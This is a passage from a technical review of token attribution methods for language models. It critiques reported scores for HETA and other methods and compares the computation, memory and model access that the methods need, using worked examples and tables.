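It is also unclear how much the curvature helps. Pramanik and colleagues use the function $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is nearly flat when $z$ is very negative, to illustrate how the gradient can miss an effect. But the function's curvature is nearly zero there too. At $z = -6$, the slope and the curvature are both about 0.0025. HETA calculates curvature at the real input, so the curvature term would also be close to zero, and only the masking term would capture the effect.

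The published results are hard to interpret. One test joins a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question. The test score is the share of importance on the relevant tokens in the science passage minus the share on the story. Pramanik and colleagues normalise the token importance scores to sum to 1, so if none are negative, the difference can't exceed 1. But they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and 3.35 to 3.78 for ReAGent, so these numbers must be on some other scale. They also describe the labels as human annotations, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them.

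An earlier draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, also reports Soft-NC and Soft-NS results. On a test with distracting sentences, HETA had a Soft-NC of 10.3 on GPT-J, and ReAGent had 1.68. Several other methods have negative Soft-NS values, which the formula given earlier can't produce, so these results must also use a different scale. Both measures also reward larger scores, as Huang and Chan showed. HETA's large lead may therefore be weak evidence about which tokens it ranks highest, and a test that depends only on the ranking would be more convincing.

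## What the methods cost to compute

The compute needed for attribution scores depends mainly on how often a method has to run the model. For example, given a prompt of 2,000 tokens in 100 sentences, a model writes a response of 500 tokens in 25 sentences in 500 steps, one for each token. Computing the probability of every response token afterwards takes a single forward pass, because all 2,500 tokens already exist and the model can process them together.

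The pass counts and storage sizes for this example are arithmetic, not measurements.

### Passes through the model

Leave-one-out takes one forward pass for each unit it removes from the prompt. That is 2,000 passes by token or 100 by sentence, plus one on the unaltered text. Each pass gives the removal's effect on all 500 response tokens, so scoring them separately requires no extra passes. CAGE also uses how response tokens depend on earlier ones, so leave-one-out must then perturb the response as well, which raises the count to 2,500 passes by token or 125 by sentence.

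In a model that generates text, masking a token doesn't affect earlier positions, so these passes can reuse the earlier keys and values if the software stores them. Masking a prompt token then requires recomputing about 1,500 of the 2,500 positions on average.

The cost of Integrated Gradients, by contrast, grows with the number of targets, because a backward pass gives the slopes for all the input tokens but for only one target. With 20 steps between the reference and the real input, each target takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. For a response of 500 tokens in 25 sentences, computing a separate row for each token takes 10,000 of each, and computing one for each sentence takes 500 of each. The rows could in principle share their forward passes, because later tokens can't affect earlier predictions, but each row would still need its own 20 backward passes.

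| Method | Whole response as one target | Separate row for each response token |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, by token | 2,000 forward | 2,500 forward |
| Leave-one-out, by sentence | 100 forward | 125 forward |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward | 10,000 forward, 10,000 backward |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 500 forward, 500 backward |
| DeltaTrace | 2 forward, 1 reverse | – |
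| FlashTrace, one hop | 1 forward, 2 span scorings | – |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| DecompX | 1 forward, with many vectors per position | the same pass |
| AT2, after training | 1 forward | 1 forward |

AT2 also has to be trained once for each language model, which took 64,000 forward passes when Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for every new response, so AT2 requires fewer total passes after about 2,000 responses. Compared with leave-one-out at 2,000 passes per response, it would require fewer after 32 responses. The point at which AT2 actually saves computation depends on length, because a pass over a short training example takes less computation than a pass over 2,500 tokens.

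Nearly all of CAGE's computation goes into filling the table. Tracing one answer token back to the prompt then takes about a million multiplications, compared with about 20 trillion for a forward pass over 2,500 tokens in a model with 8 billion parameters. VTRACE's sum over all paths takes similarly little computation if the software solves for the required totals instead of computing the whole inverse matrix. VTRACE also needs three masked runs to set the balance between image and text.

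### Work that the pass count leaves out

DecompX runs the model once, but in our example it keeps about 1,250 parts per position on average, one for each input token that could have contributed. The model's linear layers process each part separately, so the run takes roughly as much arithmetic as 1,250 ordinary passes. DecompX was designed for encoders such as BERT, whose inputs are much shorter.

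Rollout's extra work depends on how many positions we want to explain. To explain all of them, we multiply two full 2,500 × 2,500 matrices per layer, which takes 15.6 billion multiplications. To explain only one, we can start with its row in the last layer and multiply that row by one matrix at a time, which takes 6.25 million multiplications per layer.

FlashTrace saves work by adding up attention weights before it multiplies them by vectors. Let $N$ be the total number of tokens, $M$ the number in the target span, $D$ the size of the model's vectors and $L$ the number of layers. Pan and colleagues give these growth rates for scoring each target token separately and for one FlashTrace scoring step:

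$$\text{token by token: } L \cdot M \cdot N \cdot D, \qquad \text{FlashTrace: } L \cdot N \cdot (M + D)$$

With $N = 2{,}500$, $M = 500$ and $D = 4{,}096$, this is 5.12 billion operations per layer against 11.5 million, or about 450 times as many. Pan and colleagues describe FlashTrace's computation as linear in the length of the context. This holds for a target span of fixed length, but if the response grows with the context, the $M \cdot N$ term grows with the square of the length. The attention calculation in FlashTrace's initial forward pass also grows with the square of the length.

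DeltaTrace also takes more computation than its three passes alone, because it saves memory by recomputing the internal values of both runs, one layer at a time, during the reverse pass.

### Why attention matrices take so much memory

Every attention head computes a weight for each pair of positions, so the number of attention weights grows with the square of the input length. Our 2,500-token example has 6.25 million pairs. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, storing all the attention weights at two bytes each would take 12.8 GB, not much less than the 16 GB that 8 billion parameters take up. The attention weights would take 51 GB at 5,000 tokens and 1,280 GB at 25,000.

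Many methods don't need the whole matrix. Averaged attention and AT2 use only the weights from the response tokens, which take 2.6 GB in the example. Rollout needs the weights from every position but averages the heads in each layer, so 0.4 GB is enough if the software averages them as it computes each layer. DecompX needs more memory because it stores vectors instead of single weights. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, one layer would take about 26 GB. In BERT, with 512 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, one layer takes 0.4 GB.

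Modern software usually avoids storing the attention matrix even when it runs the model normally. It uses fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which are GPU programs that combine several steps of the attention calculation. A fused kernel processes the matrix in small blocks called tiles. For each position, it keeps a running total of the softmax exponentials and a running sum of the value vectors multiplied by those exponentials.

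Suppose the exponentials in the first tile add up to 3 and their products with the values add up to 6. The second tile adds 1 to the sum of exponentials and 10 to the sum of products, so the head's output is 16 / 4 = 4. The kernel discards each tile after updating these sums, so the attention weights are no longer available to methods that need them.

A method can work around this by using a slower attention program that returns the full matrix, or by recomputing the required weights from the queries and keys. In the example above, the total of 4 is enough to recover any weight in that row, because dividing a token's exponential by the total gives its weight. A token whose exponential is 1 has a weight of 1/4.

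DeltaTrace uses this approach with its own tiles. It reconstructs one tile of attention weights for both the real run and the reference run, updates the slopes for the queries, keys and values, and reuses the memory for the next tile. Its softmax rule subtracts an average over a whole row, so DeltaTrace goes through the tiles once to compute those averages and again to pass the slopes back. Liang and colleagues give the storage per head as proportional to $N d$, where $d$ is the size of the head's vectors. The arithmetic is still proportional to $N^2 d$.

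Pan and colleagues state that FlashTrace's working memory grows with $N + D$ and doesn't depend on the length of the response. This figure leaves out the attention matrices, which take space proportional to $L N^2$ if FlashTrace stores them, though Pan and colleagues note that it can recompute them instead. FlashTrace also keeps three vectors per position in every layer, which would take about 2 GB in our example.

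For averaged attention, *Tokengeist* saves the vectors entering each layer and recomputes only the attention from the tokens being explained. It describes this in one appendix as a way to avoid the slower attention program, but reports in another that all four models used that program anyway. Its run times may therefore be longer than necessary.

Backward passes take extra memory because they normally need the internal values from the forward pass. Tests of AtMan from 2023 used models with 6 to 34 billion parameters on one 80 GB GPU, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Gradient times input needed over 50% more memory than a plain forward pass and failed on the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, 34 billion parameters take 68 GB, so another 50% would not fit. The version of Integrated Gradients in those tests ran out of memory in many settings.

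AtMan needs only forward passes, so it avoids the extra memory, but it takes far longer. Explaining a text of 1,024 tokens took 1,024 passes. The plots use a time scale of hundreds of seconds for AtMan and 2 seconds for gradient times input. The passes are independent, so several GPUs could run them in parallel.

The 2023 results are no longer a good reason to avoid all methods that use a backward pass. DeltaTrace recomputes internal values layer by layer, and its peak memory use on Qwen3-8B was 18.76 GB, including about 16 GB for the model itself.

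### Measured times

Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than Information Flow Routes, the fastest of the other methods they tested. On five 80 GB A800 GPUs, with a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes. These rounded times give a ratio of at least 114, so the figure of 130 presumably comes from the exact times.

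The speedup is large because Information Flow Routes had to explain 5,000 tokens one at a time. On MorehopQA, where the reasoning is much shorter, tracing every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72, making it about 16 times faster. The FlashTrace paper describes this as a reduction from hours to seconds, but its own figures show that the slower method also took only seconds.

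The formulas above predict a ratio of about 2,250 at the lengths in the speed test, far more than the measured 130. Operation counts are a poor guide to exact running times because both methods also have to run the model itself, and some operations use a GPU much more efficiently than others.

Pan and colleagues also ran the gradient-based methods once per output token and averaged the scores. A single explanation of the whole response needs only one backward pass from the summed log-probability, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the separate gradients. The same shortcut works for AttnLRP, because its modified local derivatives are fixed after the forward pass. The speed test therefore overstates the time these methods need. Information Flow Routes can't use this shortcut, because it sets negative contributions to zero separately for each target.

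Pan and colleagues estimate that methods that mask text typically run 20 to 50 times faster when they mask sentences instead of tokens. In our example, they run 20 times faster. However, masking whole sentences gives every token in a sentence the same score.

DeltaTrace and FlashTrace take about the same time. Liang and colleagues ran both on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, half from the retrieval task with two keys and half from MorehopQA. They took the median of three runs for each example and added up the medians:

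| Method | Total time | Average per example | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaTrace | 11.40 s | 0.71 s | 18.76 GB |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 12.16 s | 0.76 s | 21.49 GB |

The times cover the complete calculation, including both of DeltaTrace's forward runs. Liang and colleagues don't state which GPU they used for this comparison, though they name a MetaX C550 for a separate test with responses of increasing length. With only 16 examples, a 6% difference in time is too small to favour either method, but DeltaTrace's lower memory use is a clearer advantage.

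AT2 is faster still once it has its coefficients. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and one A100 GPU, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it more than twice as fast as one forward pass and eight times as fast as one backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. These speeds require the software to have saved either the weights or the model's internal vectors while generating the response. For a stored transcript, AT2 first needs a forward pass to produce them, and that pass takes most of the time.

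### The cost of tracing conversations

*Tokengeist* repeats its base method at each turn it traces. Following three earlier turns for up to eight steps could require thousands of calls ($3^8 = 6{,}561$). In practice, the graphs averaged about 7 turns for ConFETTI and 18 for TauBench. Many paths end early, the fixed links from tool results need no model run, and the method never explains the same turn twice.

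These are the average times per claim on one A100 GPU with 80 GB:

| Base method | ConFETTI, direct scores | ConFETTI, re-attribution | TauBench, re-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| AT2 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 1.4 s |
| AttnTrace | 3 s | 12 s | 17 s |
| ContextCite | 9.5 s | 23.3 s | 70.0 s |

AttnTrace averages attention over 30 runs on random parts of the context, and ContextCite used 64 runs with random removals. Repeating these runs at every turn multiplies the computation. On TauBench, ContextCite took less than 52.4 seconds for half of the claims, but 817 seconds for the slowest. The ContextCite figures are for Qwen2.5-7B alone, while the others summarise four models.

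The main experiments comprised 86,208 attribution runs and took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of 4.9 seconds per run. They covered four models, 3,592 claims and six methods (averaged attention, AT2 and AttnTrace, each with and without re-attribution). AttnTrace with re-attribution took 17 seconds per claim on TauBench, which accounts for about 59 of the 117 hours. Averaged attention with re-attribution would need about 4 hours for the same claims and models. The ContextCite runs took more than another 36 hours, which are not included in the 117.

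Memory also limited ContextCite. Its runs produced a logit for every vocabulary entry at every position, so *Tokengeist* had to keep each batch under 32,768 tokens. With 2,500 tokens per run, as in our example, 13 masked versions would fit in one batch.

### What access each method needs

Some methods work with output probabilities alone, while others need the model's weights so that they can read or change its internal calculations:

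| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Probability of a given response | leave-one-out, ContextCite |
| Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | context length probing, ReAGent |
| Attention weights or internal vectors | averaged attention, rollout, AT2, DecompX, Information Flow Routes, FlashTrace, VTRACE |
| Control over attention scores | AtMan |
| A backward pass through the model | Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP, DeltaTrace |

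CAGE has the same requirements as its base method. With leave-one-out, it can explain a model whose weights are secret, as long as the service returns the probability of a response that the user supplies. If the service gives probabilities only for the next token, the user needs a separate request for each response token. Masking 100 sentences one at a time would then take 50,000 requests for a 500-token response, instead of 100. The service must also return the probability of each response token, even when masking has made that token very unlikely.

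Some methods need more than the weights. DeltaTrace needs a rule for every kind of operation in the model, so Liang and colleagues had to derive new ones for Gated DeltaNet. AT2 needs coefficients for each particular model, and *Tokengeist* tested only four models because only those had published coefficients.
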